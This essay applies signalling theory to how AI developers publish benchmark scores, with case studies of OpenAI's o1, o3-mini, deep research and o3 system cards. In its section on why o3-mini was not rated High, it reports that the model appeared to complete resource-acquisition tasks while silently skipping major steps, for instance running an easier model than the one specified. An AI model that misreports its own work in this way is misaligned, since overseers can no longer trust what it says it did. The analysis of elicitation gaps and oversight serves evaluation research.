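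Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". Their own example is a firm that wants bond raters to believe it is doing well and its union to believe it is doing badly. The result is fragile. If safeguards cost 30 in the AI example, the developer of a capable model would deny its ability. If a false reputation brought in as much as a true one, the developer of a weak model would exaggerate its ability unless safeguards cost at least as much as the extra sales brought in. Developers of both capable and weak models would then be honest only if the cost of safeguards exactly equaled the income from extra sales.

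One audience can also spoil communication with the other, which Farrell and Gibbons call "subversion". They describe a firm whose public statements reach both investors and a rival considering entering its market. The rival can learn something true from the statements if the firm cares more about investors, but if the firm cares more about keeping the rival out, investors can no longer rely on the statements either. By the same logic, strict safety reviewers could make the scores that customers see less reliable.

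There is some evidence that people behave this way. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the game in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed what speakers communicated. Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public, but this can fail when there are more than two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found exceptions with three types of speaker, and a benchmark has many more than three possible scores.

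Outsiders can check some benchmark scores, so the scores are not quite cheap talk. They are more like a firm's choice of accounting method, another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples. Suppose a shop buys an item for $10, later buys an identical one for $15, and then sells one for $20. Its profit is $10 if it counts the older item as sold and $5 if it counts the newer one. Accountants accept both methods. Reporting the higher profit pleases investors but raises the tax bill. During the inflation of the 1970s, many firms kept the method that made them pay more tax, which puzzled economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that these firms wanted investors to see high profits.

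A developer choosing between legitimate test setups is in a similar position. But a firm's tax depends directly on its reported profit, whereas AI developers define their thresholds in words. The disadvantage of a high score therefore depends on what reviewers conclude from it, and the developer can try to influence their conclusion with arguments as well as the score.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration. Its lowest and highest scores are the ones o3-mini got with two different scaffolds, but the threshold and the payoffs are hypothetical. A developer can get any whole-number score from 39 to 61 by choosing the setup. It gains 1 from buyers for every point it reports, and loses L if the reported score reaches 50. The payoff from reporting a score s is

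- s, if s is below 50
- s − L, if s is 50 or more

The developer's best choice is to report either 49 or 61. The highest score that avoids the loss L is 49, and a developer that accepts the loss may as well report 61. It prefers 49 if 49 is greater than 61 − L, that is, if L is greater than 12.

| L | Payoff from reporting 49 | Payoff from reporting 61 | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
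| 5 | 49 | 56 | 61 |
| 12 | 49 | 49 | Either |
| 20 | 49 | 41 | 49 |

When L is 20, the developer still publishes a genuine result. It just uses a worse setup than it could have.

Now suppose the developer can publish separate scores under different setups, such as 61 on the launch page and 49 in the system card. It gets the full benefit of the 61 from buyers and avoids L, however large L is. It no longer has to report a high score to reviewers in order to attract buyers, or advertise a lower one to satisfy reviewers.

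The developer's incentive also depends on how good the model really is. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, analysed a regulated company that has reasons both to overstate and to understate its costs. Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, explain the set-up. The company knows its costs and the regulator does not, and companies with higher unit costs have lower fixed costs, so a company that overstates one must understate the other. Companies with low unit costs want to overstate them, and those with high unit costs want to understate them. The regulator's best policy is to treat companies within a middle range of unit costs alike.

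Something similar happens in the benchmark example if the highest score a model can get, M, varies. With one public score and L = 20, a developer reports M if it is below 50, and reports 49 if M is between 50 and 68. From 70 upwards it reports M again, because sales now outweigh the cost (at 69 the two options are equally good). Scores would therefore bunch just below the threshold, and a reader who saw a 49 could conclude only that M was somewhere from 49 to 69. The bunching arises here because the developer reacts to a fixed threshold, whereas in Lewis and Sappington's model it arises from a policy that the regulator designs.

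### Whether anyone compares the scores

Publishing separate scores works only if reviewers overlook the higher one or accept that it doesn't count. Suppose they notice it with probability p and, if they do, impose L as though the developer had reported 61 to them. The developer's expected payoff is 61 − pL. With L = 20, this is better than reporting 49 everywhere if p is below 60%.

With L = 5, comparing the scores does not by itself deter a developer from publishing a lower score for reviewers. A developer that reports 61 everywhere loses 5 for certain, so it does no worse by publishing the lower score and hoping that reviewers miss the other one. If the inconsistency also brings a further penalty F, such as bad press, the payoff from reporting two scores becomes 61 − p(L + F). With F = 15, the developer does better to report 61 everywhere once p is above 25%.

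*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that companies would find selective disclosure harder to sustain if a model's documentation, usage policy and licence all had to agree. The same presumably applies to launch pages and system cards, but someone has to keep comparing them, and a reward for catching offenders may not be enough incentive. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which AI companies behave safely only if their regulator is good at detecting unsafe practices, which costs the regulator money. If the regulator earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, it earns no bounties once they all behave safely. It then stops paying for good detection, and the companies become unsafe again.

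Two other recent models cover related problems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a game between a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it. The regulator decides which company must meet a minimum safety level and how high to set it. The companies share the revenue and decide how much to invest, but not which test results to publish. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how well tests track a growing danger, including how far they underestimate it and how late they detect it. It leaves incentives for low-quality auditing as an open question, and suggests that one warning sign would be money going to tests that are unlikely to reduce the underestimate or the delay.

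### The case for sharing a benchmark

Judging by the example, giving reviewers a benchmark that plays no part in advertising may not be safer. A high score on a test that buyers never see earns the developer nothing, so even L = 1 is enough to keep the reported score below 50. The developer also has no commercial reason to fix a clumsy scaffold or pay for more attempts. With one public score on a shared test, the developer holds back only if L is more than 12.

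A public high score is also hard to deny. A company that has told customers its model fixes most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified can't easily tell officials that the model is a poor programmer. A private test such as OpenAI PRs offers less protection against such denials because its scores are of little use in advertising.

Sharing one score also has disadvantages. Developers may train their models for a test that helps sales, which can raise scores by more than it raises ability. Overestimating a model's ability is a less dangerous error for a safety reviewer than underestimating it, but the possibility of inflated scores gives the developer a plausible reason to dismiss a high one. Sharing also works less well as safeguards get more expensive, because the developer then has more reason to keep the score below the threshold, even though buyers will see it too.

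Competitors also read these scores. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that results on dangerous capabilities often correlate with a model's overall ability, so a developer might learn from a rival's safety report that it is falling behind, and cut back on safety to catch up. The paper suggests, among other options, reporting only that a model has passed a threshold. Rivals would then learn less, but outsiders would lose the figures they need to compare a system card with a launch page.

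### What strategic reporting would look like

The worked example simplifies the reviewers' position. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide on safeguards work for the developer and can see unpublished results, so a low public score need not mislead them. The score could still influence officials, journalists and courts. The staff who run the tests may know which result their employer would prefer. The example also assumes that crossing a threshold hurts the company. If announcing that a model had crossed the threshold impressed enough customers, the developer would have no reason to report a lower score.

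With those reservations, the theory makes predictions that readers can check against published documents. It predicts that developers will understate their scores only where crossing a threshold would hurt them. OpenAI's 2023 rules banned releases only for models rated High or above, so the company had little reason to avoid a Medium rating. A high score reported in support of a Medium rating is therefore weak evidence of candour. The theory also predicts that the incentive to stay below High weakened when OpenAI dropped the ban in April 2025.

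Test setups should also differ, with the launch page using a better scaffold, more attempts or more reasoning effort than the safety tests on the same benchmark. The gap should be largest near a costly threshold. A company that followed its own commitments to elicitation would instead put at least as much effort into the safety tests as into the advertised ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would make this easier to check by asking developers whether their results came from a version other than the released one, which audiences received the results and when, and whether any evaluations went unreported.

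Thresholds without numbers also let a developer report 61 in both places and argue that it doesn't amount to the dangerous ability. Outsiders might then see the company discount a benchmark only once its models did well on it. That timing wouldn't prove a motive, because benchmarks often turn out to be worse measures than their designers hoped. Outsiders would learn more if the company had committed to an interpretation before seeing the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting checklist, recommends that developers publish in advance what evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk. It accepts that they may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a binding cutoff.

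### Innocent explanations

Most of these patterns could also arise without any attempt to mislead. Safety testers need time before a release, so they may have to use an older checkpoint while the marketing staff wait for the final one. They may keep an outdated scaffold to compare new models with old ones. Sometimes the problem is with the tools, as it seems to have been when o3-mini scored zero on OpenAI PRs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers may have left out details because they didn't think them important or because of some practical constraint.

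These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Cause of a low score in a system card | What else outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Deliberate shading | Similar gaps near other costly thresholds, and few where crossing costs little |
| Deadlines | Thin testing in every category, including those where no threshold is near |
| An older checkpoint | A higher score when testers run the same setup on the released model |
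| Weak tooling | Tool errors in the records of the test, and a jump in the score after a repair |

A team that is short of time is likely to fix a scaffold that makes the product look bad to customers before one that makes it look safe. The incentives in the worked example could therefore lower the scores in system cards without anyone deciding to hide anything. A reader can't tell from a single gap between two documents whether the cause was this kind of neglect or an ordinary mistake, but a series of gaps that all favoured the company would be harder to put down to chance.

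## Case reports: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini

In December 2024, OpenAI published a safety document, called a system card, in which its new model, o1, scored lower on some tests than o1-preview, the early version it was replacing. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released o3-mini and published three different scores for it on SWE-bench Verified, the highest of which was in that model's safety document. Together, the two releases are a fair first test of whether OpenAI understated its models' abilities to safety reviewers.

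### The argument over o1

Dylan Patel, an analyst who covers AI and the chip industry, noticed the o1 results on launch day and posted that the model was "worse than the o1 preview in many ways", going by OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected, though he said he wasn't sure, that OpenAI had made o1 more practical to run by storing its weights less precisely or cutting its thinking time. Patel was treating safety tests as information about the product, which is natural when the same benchmarks are also used to advertise models.

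An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmark results did not come from the release version. OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and Roon insisted that the released o1 beat o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Someone then asked why the company didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon blamed the speed of progress, and added that preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase what they can do.

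The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), collected this exchange and was not reassured by it. He had already drafted a review that assumed the card described o1, and in it he had refused to believe the autonomy results, which showed almost no improvement over o1-preview. METR had tested o1 separately and found that it did about as well as people given two hours per task, twice the figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Once he learned about the checkpoint, the flat charts made sense to him, but he could no longer learn anything from them about the model people were using.

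Roon's distinction between certifying and showcasing fairly describes what the two kinds of test are for, but it is a poor excuse for testing a weaker model. If OpenAI draws a launch chart from a weak checkpoint, it undersells its product and loses some customers. Certification needs the strongest version more, because a safety test on a weak checkpoint may miss a dangerous ability that the released model has.

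A better argument for using an earlier checkpoint is that if it falls far short of a threshold, and the remaining training can add only a little, another round of tests is unlikely to change the rating. OpenAI made roughly this argument for parts of o3-mini's testing. In the o3-mini card, it named the two checkpoints it had used, said they shared a base model and differed by "small incremental post training improvements", and judged that the findings from the earlier one still held. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did not even say in the o1 card that the results were out of date. Readers had to learn this from an employee's social media posts.

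### What OpenAI had and hadn't tested

Mowshowitz objected mainly that the released version of o1 lacked a proper assessment at the time. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. He assumed the company had privately repeated the tests on the final model and on o1 pro, a more powerful version, and that the ratings still applied, but he pointed out he couldn't know this until OpenAI said so.

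He also doubted that the testers had got the most out of the checkpoint they did use. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures in its own tests of o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had been trained on. For example, if a model passed 30 of 100 tasks and 70% of its 70 failures were spurious, a version without those 49 spurious failures might pass as many as 79.

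Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI's own autonomy and cybersecurity tests had the same weakness. He wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if o1 really belonged at Medium in more categories, though High would have surprised him. He worried that the same combination of mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a High model as Medium and release it.

He sent OpenAI a draft of his post on the morning of 11 December and asked which results described the full o1 or o1 pro, and how the company would handle this in future. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply. Two and a half days is a short time for a company to answer a blogger, so the lack of a substantive reply doesn't show much by itself.

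On 17 December, OpenAI released a newly trained version of o1 to software developers. In *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers*, OpenAI (2024) published results for that exact version, "ensuring developers have up-to-date benchmarks". The new o1 scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% and 42.0% for o1-preview. OpenAI even included a multilingual mathematics test on which o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview. It published no new safety results, and instead referred back to the o1 card and the "frontier capabilities" evaluated there, which it said the new version maintained.

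OpenAI retested o1 for customers within two weeks of the first release, but relied on the older tests for safety. Part of the reason may be that some of the safety tests take more time or labor. A computer can run and mark a mathematics test quickly, whereas MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours for each competition and some of the biological tests require human experts. However, SWE-bench Verified was also one of the preparedness tests, and OpenAI evidently had time to rerun it.

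The new scores support Roon's claim that later versions of o1 were better than o1-preview at programming, but they don't show whether this was true on MLE-bench, the test Roon had specifically mentioned. In the o3-mini card, o1-preview was still ahead of o1 when models had ten attempts at each competition, and the two were similar with fewer attempts. OpenAI did not specify which version of o1 it used in that comparison. For the hacking contests, it said that it had copied the scores of o1 and earlier models from previous cards. Readers would therefore judge the next model against results labeled "o1" that probably came from the weak checkpoint.

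The direction of the error fits the theory that a developer would understate ability in its safety documents, but OpenAI had no obvious motive to do so. It could have released o1 with a Medium rating for autonomy, since the model already had Medium ratings in two other categories. Mowshowitz also found little or no improvement in persuasion and in knowledge of nuclear weapons. Testing an old checkpoint would explain this pattern, because it would weaken the results in every category.

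A commenter on his post proposed a different motive. Detailed cards help rivals point out a model's weaknesses, so a company might publish a bad card to avoid both transparency and the bad press of publishing none. That seems unlikely for o1, because its card gave critics weaknesses to point out, and Patel did so within hours.

### Three scores for o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025), citing a report in Wired, says this was earlier than planned. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a rival reasoning model that set off a fall in AI stocks. OpenAI was therefore offering customers a cheaper model while investors were asking whether its models cost too much.

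It published these scores on SWE-bench Verified, all with the model's reasoning effort set to high:

| Score | Where it appeared | Scaffold | Version of o3-mini | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | System card, and the text of the launch page | Agentless 1.0 | Launch candidate | 5 |
| About 49% | Chart on the launch page | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 61% | System card, and the text of the launch page | OpenAI's internal tools | A slightly different, non-final checkpoint | 4 |

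Agentless is a public scaffold that leads a model through fixed steps, first finding the relevant code and then writing a change. It is called Agentless because the model does not choose its own next action. OpenAI had used it in August 2024, when it was the best open-source scaffold for GPT-4o. OpenAI designed the internal scaffold, by contrast, for "efficient iterative file editing and debugging", so a model can change a file, see what goes wrong and try again.

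The two setups also count attempts differently. Both scores are pass@1, which OpenAI estimated by averaging over several attempts at each task. With Agentless, it averaged only the attempts in which the model produced a valid change to the code, and counted a task as failed if there were none. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, of which three produce no valid change and one of the other two is correct. The usual method gives it 20% for that task, and OpenAI's method gives it 50%. The rule can only raise a model's score, which makes the 39% look even weaker. OpenAI said that invalid attempts made no significant difference with the internal tools.

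The 22-point gap is about 105 tasks. Most of it probably comes from the scaffold, since OpenAI said the checkpoints differed only slightly, but nobody outside the company can separate the two causes. The card is also inconsistent about which model was tested. Near the beginning, OpenAI stated that apart from red teaming (having outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour) and two persuasion tests, "all other evaluations are on the final model", but 26 pages later it disclosed that the 61% came from a non-final checkpoint.

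All three scores cover the same 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a subset OpenAI also used for o3 and o4-mini in April. The subset affects the results much less than the scaffold does. A score of 61% means that o3-mini solved about 291 of the 477 tasks on average. Its score on the full benchmark would be between 58.2%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 62.8%, if it solved them all. A comparison with a rival's score on all 500 tasks could therefore be off by up to about three points.

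### The score on the launch chart

Even the middle score is uncertain. In its description of the chart for people who can't see it, OpenAI gave o3-mini 48.9%, but the news site The Decoder reproduced the chart with 49.3%. The lower number matches o1's December score, so whoever wrote the description may have read the wrong bar. They may also have worked from an earlier draft, because the descriptions of two other charts on the page give o3-mini lower scores than OpenAI reported for it a month later.

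The difference matters slightly because OpenAI claimed next to the chart that o3-mini was "our highest performing released model" on this benchmark. If the correct figure is 49.3%, o3-mini beat o1's December score by 0.4 points, or about two tasks, but if it is 48.9%, the two models tied.

A comparison in the system card undermines the claim more seriously. OpenAI ran both models with Agentless, and o1 scored 48% to o3-mini's 39%. A customer who used that scaffold would have done better with the older model. OpenAI printed the 39% on the launch page, directly below the chart, and referred readers to the card. But it left out o1's 48%, so readers of the page couldn't tell that the ranking depended on the setup. The launch page does favour the flattering comparison here, though a reader who followed the link could find the other one in a few minutes.

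### How o3-mini became OpenAI's first Medium for autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the card that o3-mini's performance on SWE-bench Verified "demonstrates its ability to competently execute well-specified ...". "Well-specified coding tasks" comes from the definition of Medium in the 2023 framework. OpenAI did not say in the card what score it took to indicate Medium, so outsiders can't check how far o3-mini was above that threshold.

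Only its 61% score sets o3-mini apart from o1, which OpenAI had rated Low. With Agentless, o3-mini scored nine points below o1, and by that result alone it would have looked like a step backwards. If the testers had used only that public scaffold, OpenAI could have rated o3-mini Low and had a published number to support the rating.

OpenAI used Agentless for every model in the comparison, except in one run of o3-mini with internal tools. It published no score for o1 with those tools. If they had added about 22 points to o1's 48%, o1 would have scored about 70%, and it would be hard to argue that it couldn't carry out well-specified coding tasks. o1 might have gained much less, because the internal scaffold relies on tool use, and Mowshowitz reported a general view that o1 was bad at it. But it is quite possible that Mowshowitz's suspicion about o1 was correct, and that o3-mini was only the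 first model OpenAI tested well enough to notice it had reached Medium.

### Why OpenAI did not rate it High

OpenAI reported several results suggesting that o3-mini couldn't do the open-ended research work that a High rating required.

On MLE-bench, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions when it had ten attempts at each. o3-mini was more than 10% behind, presumably meaning percentage points, which would put it below 27% with ten attempts. OpenAI also tested models on practical tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up a server that runs another AI model. o3-mini outperformed the other models on several of the smaller steps, including creating a Bitcoin wallet. It also occasionally seemed to complete whole tasks, but when OpenAI's staff read the records, they found that it had skipped major parts without saying so, for instance by running an easier model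 than the one the instructions specified. They did not count those attempts as passes.

o3-mini did very well on questions from OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers. It solved 92% of the coding problems, more than the o1 models. OpenAI gave this result little weight, on the grounds that an interview question takes about an hour and a real research project takes between a month and more than a year. That objection is sound, and it applies at least as strongly to SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks take an experienced engineer less than an hour. It explains why even 61% there would not justify a High rating.

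On OpenAI PRs, the private test on OpenAI's own code, o1 scored 12% and o3-mini scored 0% with and without its safety training.

### What a zero can rule out

OpenAI suspected that the model scored zero mainly because of confusion about its tools. The testers had provided a tool for running Python code, but the model often tried to use a nonexistent tool for bash, a language for typing commands to a computer, even after repeated corrections. The conversations became very long, which OpenAI thought probably hurt its performance.

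To pass a task, a model has to do two things: get the tools to work and write the correct code. Let t be the chance that it manages the tools, and c the chance that it then writes correct code. Its expected score is

t × c

If t is zero, the score is zero whatever c is. A model that would write correct code half the time (c = 0.5) but got the tools working in only 2% of attempts (t = 0.02) would score 1%. If we know from the records that t was very low, we can learn almost nothing from a score near zero about c, which is what a safety reviewer most wants to know.

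The confidence interval doesn't help either. OpenAI calculated its intervals by drawing repeated random samples from the attempts it had recorded and seeing how much the score varied. If every recorded attempt failed, every sample also scores zero, and the interval has no width at all. OpenAI warned in the card that its method can give "overly tight bounds" in such cases. A more suitable calculation uses the fact that a model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of

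p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 failures in a row, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. Even this limit would apply only to o3-mini with the same tools and instructions.

The score of zero shows that o3-mini could not do the coding work of an OpenAI engineer with those tools, and a model that ignores repeated corrections would frustrate anyone using it as an assistant. But the score doesn't rule out that o3-mini could have done some of that work with a bash tool. Adding one, or translating the model's commands into Python, seems like a small job for a company that builds coding assistants.

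OpenAI had good reason to test o3-mini on OpenAI PRs with the scaffold that produced its 61% score on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks have the same form, and that scaffold's tools suited the model. The OpenAI PRs tasks were probably harder, as o1's score of 12% suggests, and o3-mini was less likely to have seen the answers in training, but neither difference would make a model call a tool that doesn't exist. OpenAI reported no such test, although it wrote elsewhere in the card that it aimed to test the "worst known case" using methods such as custom scaffolds.

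OpenAI also treated misleading passes and misleading failures differently. When o3-mini seemed to pass the resource tasks, staff looked more closely and removed the passes. When it scored zero on OpenAI PRs for a reason that had little to do with research, they explained the reason and kept the score. Each decision is defensible, because the model had skipped steps in the resource tasks and had failed OpenAI PRs. But together the decisions make the model look less capable, and safety assessors need to scrutinize failures at least as closely as passes.

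OpenAI gave its standard warning that the results are lower bounds and that better elicitation could "substantially increase observed performance". Yet it used the same results to conclude that o3-mini lacked the abilities required for High, which a lower bound alone can't show. The conclusion was probably right anyway, and the case for it would have been about as strong without the zero. Winning a medal in roughly a quarter of Kaggle competitions, with ten attempts at each, is far from doing novel research on a production system, and the stronger o1 had managed only 12% on OpenAI PRs.

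### The incentives at Medium and at High

OpenAI ran o3-mini with a strong scaffold, reported the resulting 61% in the system card, and raised the model's rating because of it. It also repeated the figure to customers as "maximum capability elicitation". It could easily have made the model look harmless by putting the 39% in the system card and withholding the 61%. Disclosing the higher score counts against the idea that OpenAI routinely reported lower scores to safety reviewers than to buyers.

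It doesn't count very heavily, because the higher rating did OpenAI so little harm. A Medium rating did not block release. OpenAI also rated o3-mini Medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological risks, so the model's overall rating would have been Medium even with a Low for autonomy. The only new precaution in the card specifically about self-improvement was to develop "threat models", descriptions of how things might go wrong, in preparation for more capable systems. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the loss from crossing this threshold was close to zero, so a developer that cared only about sales would also have reported the 61%.

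Crossing the High threshold would have delayed the release, and the testing looks weakest in its evidence about High. OpenAI used its best tools on the benchmark tied to Medium but ran the test closest to High with tools that the model couldn't operate, as a company trying to avoid a High rating might do.

A company in a hurry might have done the same. The internal scaffold was presumably useful to people building coding products, so someone had already funded it, whereas OpenAI PRs had no customers. If Wired was right about the release date, the safety testers also had less time than they expected. OpenAI's published explanation for the zero is further evidence of an innocent cause, because a company hiding an ability would have little reason to tell readers why the test had failed to find it. Rerunning the test on o3-mini with working tools could have settled the question. OpenAI's next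 models did far better on the test, but they were also better models, so their scores can't show how much o3-mini would have gained from working tools.

Four weeks later, OpenAI used the 61% figure in advertising. The appendix to *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the launch page for a larger model, listed o3-mini at 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified. In a note, OpenAI described the figure as "best internal performance" but did not mention that it came from a checkpoint the company had never put on sale, using tools that customers didn't have.

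## Case reports: OpenAI's later releases in 2025

OpenAI advertised its models with SWE-bench Verified from February to December 2025. By the end of the year, it was publishing a system card whose section on AI self-improvement left the benchmark out. These are the main scores it published in between:

| Model | Score | Where it appeared, and the setup | Tasks | Autonomy or self-improvement rating |
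|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (February) | 68% | System card only; internal tools, average of 4 attempts | 477 | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February) | 38.0% | Launch page, and probably the system card; "best internal performance" | Not stated on the launch page | Low |
| o3 (April) | 69.1% | Launch page; high reasoning effort | 477 | Not High |
| o3, helpful-only version (April) | 71% | System card; internal tools, average of 4 attempts | 477 | Not High |
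| o4-mini (April) | 68.1% | Launch page; high reasoning effort | 477 | Not High |
| GPT-5 (August) | 74.9% | Launch page; extended reasoning | 477 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2 (December) | 80.0% | Launch page; maximum reasoning effort | Not stated on the launch page | Not High |

In April, OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 in its system card than in its promotional material. A company trying to impress customers and reassure safety reviewers would do the reverse. The doubts about these releases mostly concern the harder tests, which OpenAI relied on to decide that a model had not reached High.

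### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, two days after o3-mini. The agent, which ran on an early version of o3, searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. On the launch page, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI advertised 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions, and a record score on GAIA, a test of questions that require browsing and other tools. The page didn't mention SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench. Leaving them out made commercial sense because OpenAI was selling the agent to people in finance, science and policy, few of whom wanted it for fixing software bugs.

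The next day OpenAI added a note to the page saying that it had rated the model Medium risk. It promised to publish a system card once it opened deep research to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, which it did on 25 February. For about three weeks, Pro customers could use the model and read its rating, but not the test results behind it.

In the card, OpenAI reported 68% on SWE-bench Verified and cited this result as the reason for a Medium rating on Model Autonomy. The testers seem to have tried hard to get a good score. They used the internal scaffold that had worked well for o3-mini. They also adjusted the settings and tools by hand for the version without safety mitigations, but for no other model.

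OpenAI described the 68% as a 20-point improvement on o1, but o1 had scored its 48% with Agentless, the weaker public scaffold. o3-mini had gained 22 points when OpenAI switched it from Agentless to the internal tools and a slightly different checkpoint, so the tools could account for the whole improvement. If so, the comparison overstates how much better the new model was, which is less dangerous in a safety document than understating it.

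The MLE-bench result is more troubling. Deep research won a medal in 11% of competitions, whereas Chan and colleagues had reported 16.9% for o1-preview, an older and generally weaker model. OpenAI tested every other model on MLE-bench with AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold, but used its internal file-editing scaffold for deep research. That choice probably explains at least part of the low score.

OpenAI may have had a good technical reason for the switch, since it had trained deep research to choose its own next step and AIDE might have suited the model badly. But OpenAI published no result with AIDE, so outsiders can't tell how much the scaffold mattered. The test result was important because the rules at the time barred OpenAI from deploying a model rated High, and customers were already using this one. A company that wanted to avoid a High rating would have had little reason to look for a better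 scaffold.

Deep research did far better on OpenAI PRs, the private test on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI reported that the model beat o1 by 30%, presumably meaning percentage points. Since o1 had scored 12%, deep research would have scored about 42%. Less than four weeks earlier, o3-mini had scored zero on the same test. Yet OpenAI used the same words to explain why neither model was High, saying that each "still performs poorly" on tests of real research ability.

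Those words fit a score of zero much better than a score of 42%. OpenAI might still have been right about deep research, because a model that fails most of the tasks even when given a written description of each change is not doing open-ended research. But OpenAI had not published what score would count as good, so it could have used the same sentence for almost any result.

### GPT-4.5 and the contamination warning

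OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. It was the company's largest model, but it did not reason at length before answering. In an appendix to the launch page, OpenAI reported that it scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, well below o3-mini. The *GPT-4.5 system card* rates it Low for autonomy.

The news site Neowin also reported the 38% score in *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*, and said it was 30% below deep research's. OpenAI had left deep research's score off that product's launch page, so Neowin probably took the comparison from a system card. If so, OpenAI gave customers and safety reviewers the same number. Judging by the ratings, if OpenAI had a cut-off for Medium on this benchmark, it was above 38% and no higher than o3-mini's 61%.

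OpenAI labelled the scores in the appendix "best internal performance", but this evidently doesn't mean the highest score OpenAI had ever published for a model. The appendix gives GPT-4o 30.7%, while OpenAI had reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024, using a public scaffold. A different version of the model or a different set of tasks could explain the gap.

In the card for deep research, one of its two February releases, OpenAI wrote that SWE-bench Verified "is a published benchmark and we consider it contaminated". On the launch page for the other, GPT-4.5, it used the same benchmark without that warning, though it did say that academic benchmarks "don't always reflect real-world usefulness".

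A warning about contamination makes a model look less dangerous to a reviewer and less impressive to a customer. OpenAI included the warning in the system card, where it helped the company, but left it off the launch page. The omission could easily have been accidental, because a system card has room for a paragraph on each test and the launch page had only a one-line footnote. Still, a four-word warning would have been simple to add to that footnote.

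### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, a day after it replaced its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) described the launch as an attempt to retake the lead in reasoning models from Google, and noted that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's benchmark results. Beebom, a technology site, compared o3's 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified with 63.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

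In the system card, OpenAI reported 71% for the helpful-only version of o3, which customers couldn't buy, and called it a "SOTA result" (state of the art). Launch pages use the same language, but this section is about whether the model might help automate AI research.

OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that almost never refuse, and it reported the higher score that resulted, which is the one a safety reviewer should want. That score exceeds the launch score by only about nine tasks out of 477, too few to show that refusals were lowering the ordinary model's score. Both documents disclose the 477-task subset. For the other tests, OpenAI specified that it had used the "launch candidate" versions of the models, which avoided the confusion over checkpoints that had made o1's card hard to interpret.

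OpenAI then argued that this record score did not matter much for the risk rating, because the tasks were too simple and the models "perform poorly" on more realistic or open-ended tests. The main evidence was as follows:

| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | 12% | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | 23% | 18% | 24% |

The scores on OpenAI PRs are averages over single attempts. With five tries at each task, o3 might have solved between 44% and about 94% of them, depending on whether it kept failing the same ones. OpenAI preferred single attempts on SWE-bench Verified because a real engineer can't see the hidden tests and so wouldn't know which attempt had worked. That reason is sensible, but a safety reviewer would still want scores for both single and repeated attempts.

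Oddly, o3 did worse than o1 at replicating papers on PaperBench, though it did much better at fixing bugs and changing OpenAI's code. OpenAI did not explain why. Perhaps the scaffold suited o3 badly, or replication depends on something that had not improved between the two models. OpenAI turned off web browsing because information about the papers is online, whereas Starace and colleagues had let their agents use the internet. Disabling browsing prevents cheating, but it also stops an agent from looking up how software works.

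I would not put much weight on any one of these scores, but the rating was probably correct. Even o4-mini's 24% is well below the 41.4% that human experts achieved after 48 hours on three of the papers. But o3's 18% is weak evidence of what o3 could do, because an older model had scored higher and nobody outside the company could find out why. The same was true of deep research's 11% on MLE-bench.

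OpenAI also changed the tests from one card to the next. It used MLE-bench for o3-mini and deep research, then left it out for o3 and o4-mini and introduced PaperBench. Readers therefore could not track results on either benchmark from February to April, though they could on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI said was too easy to settle the question.

### GPT-4.1, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, in the same week as o3. It advertised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified but reportedly published no system card, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). That is a reasonable argument about danger, since o3 was stronger and did have a card. But OpenAI still used the benchmark to sell GPT-4.1 without publishing any view of what the score implied about risk.

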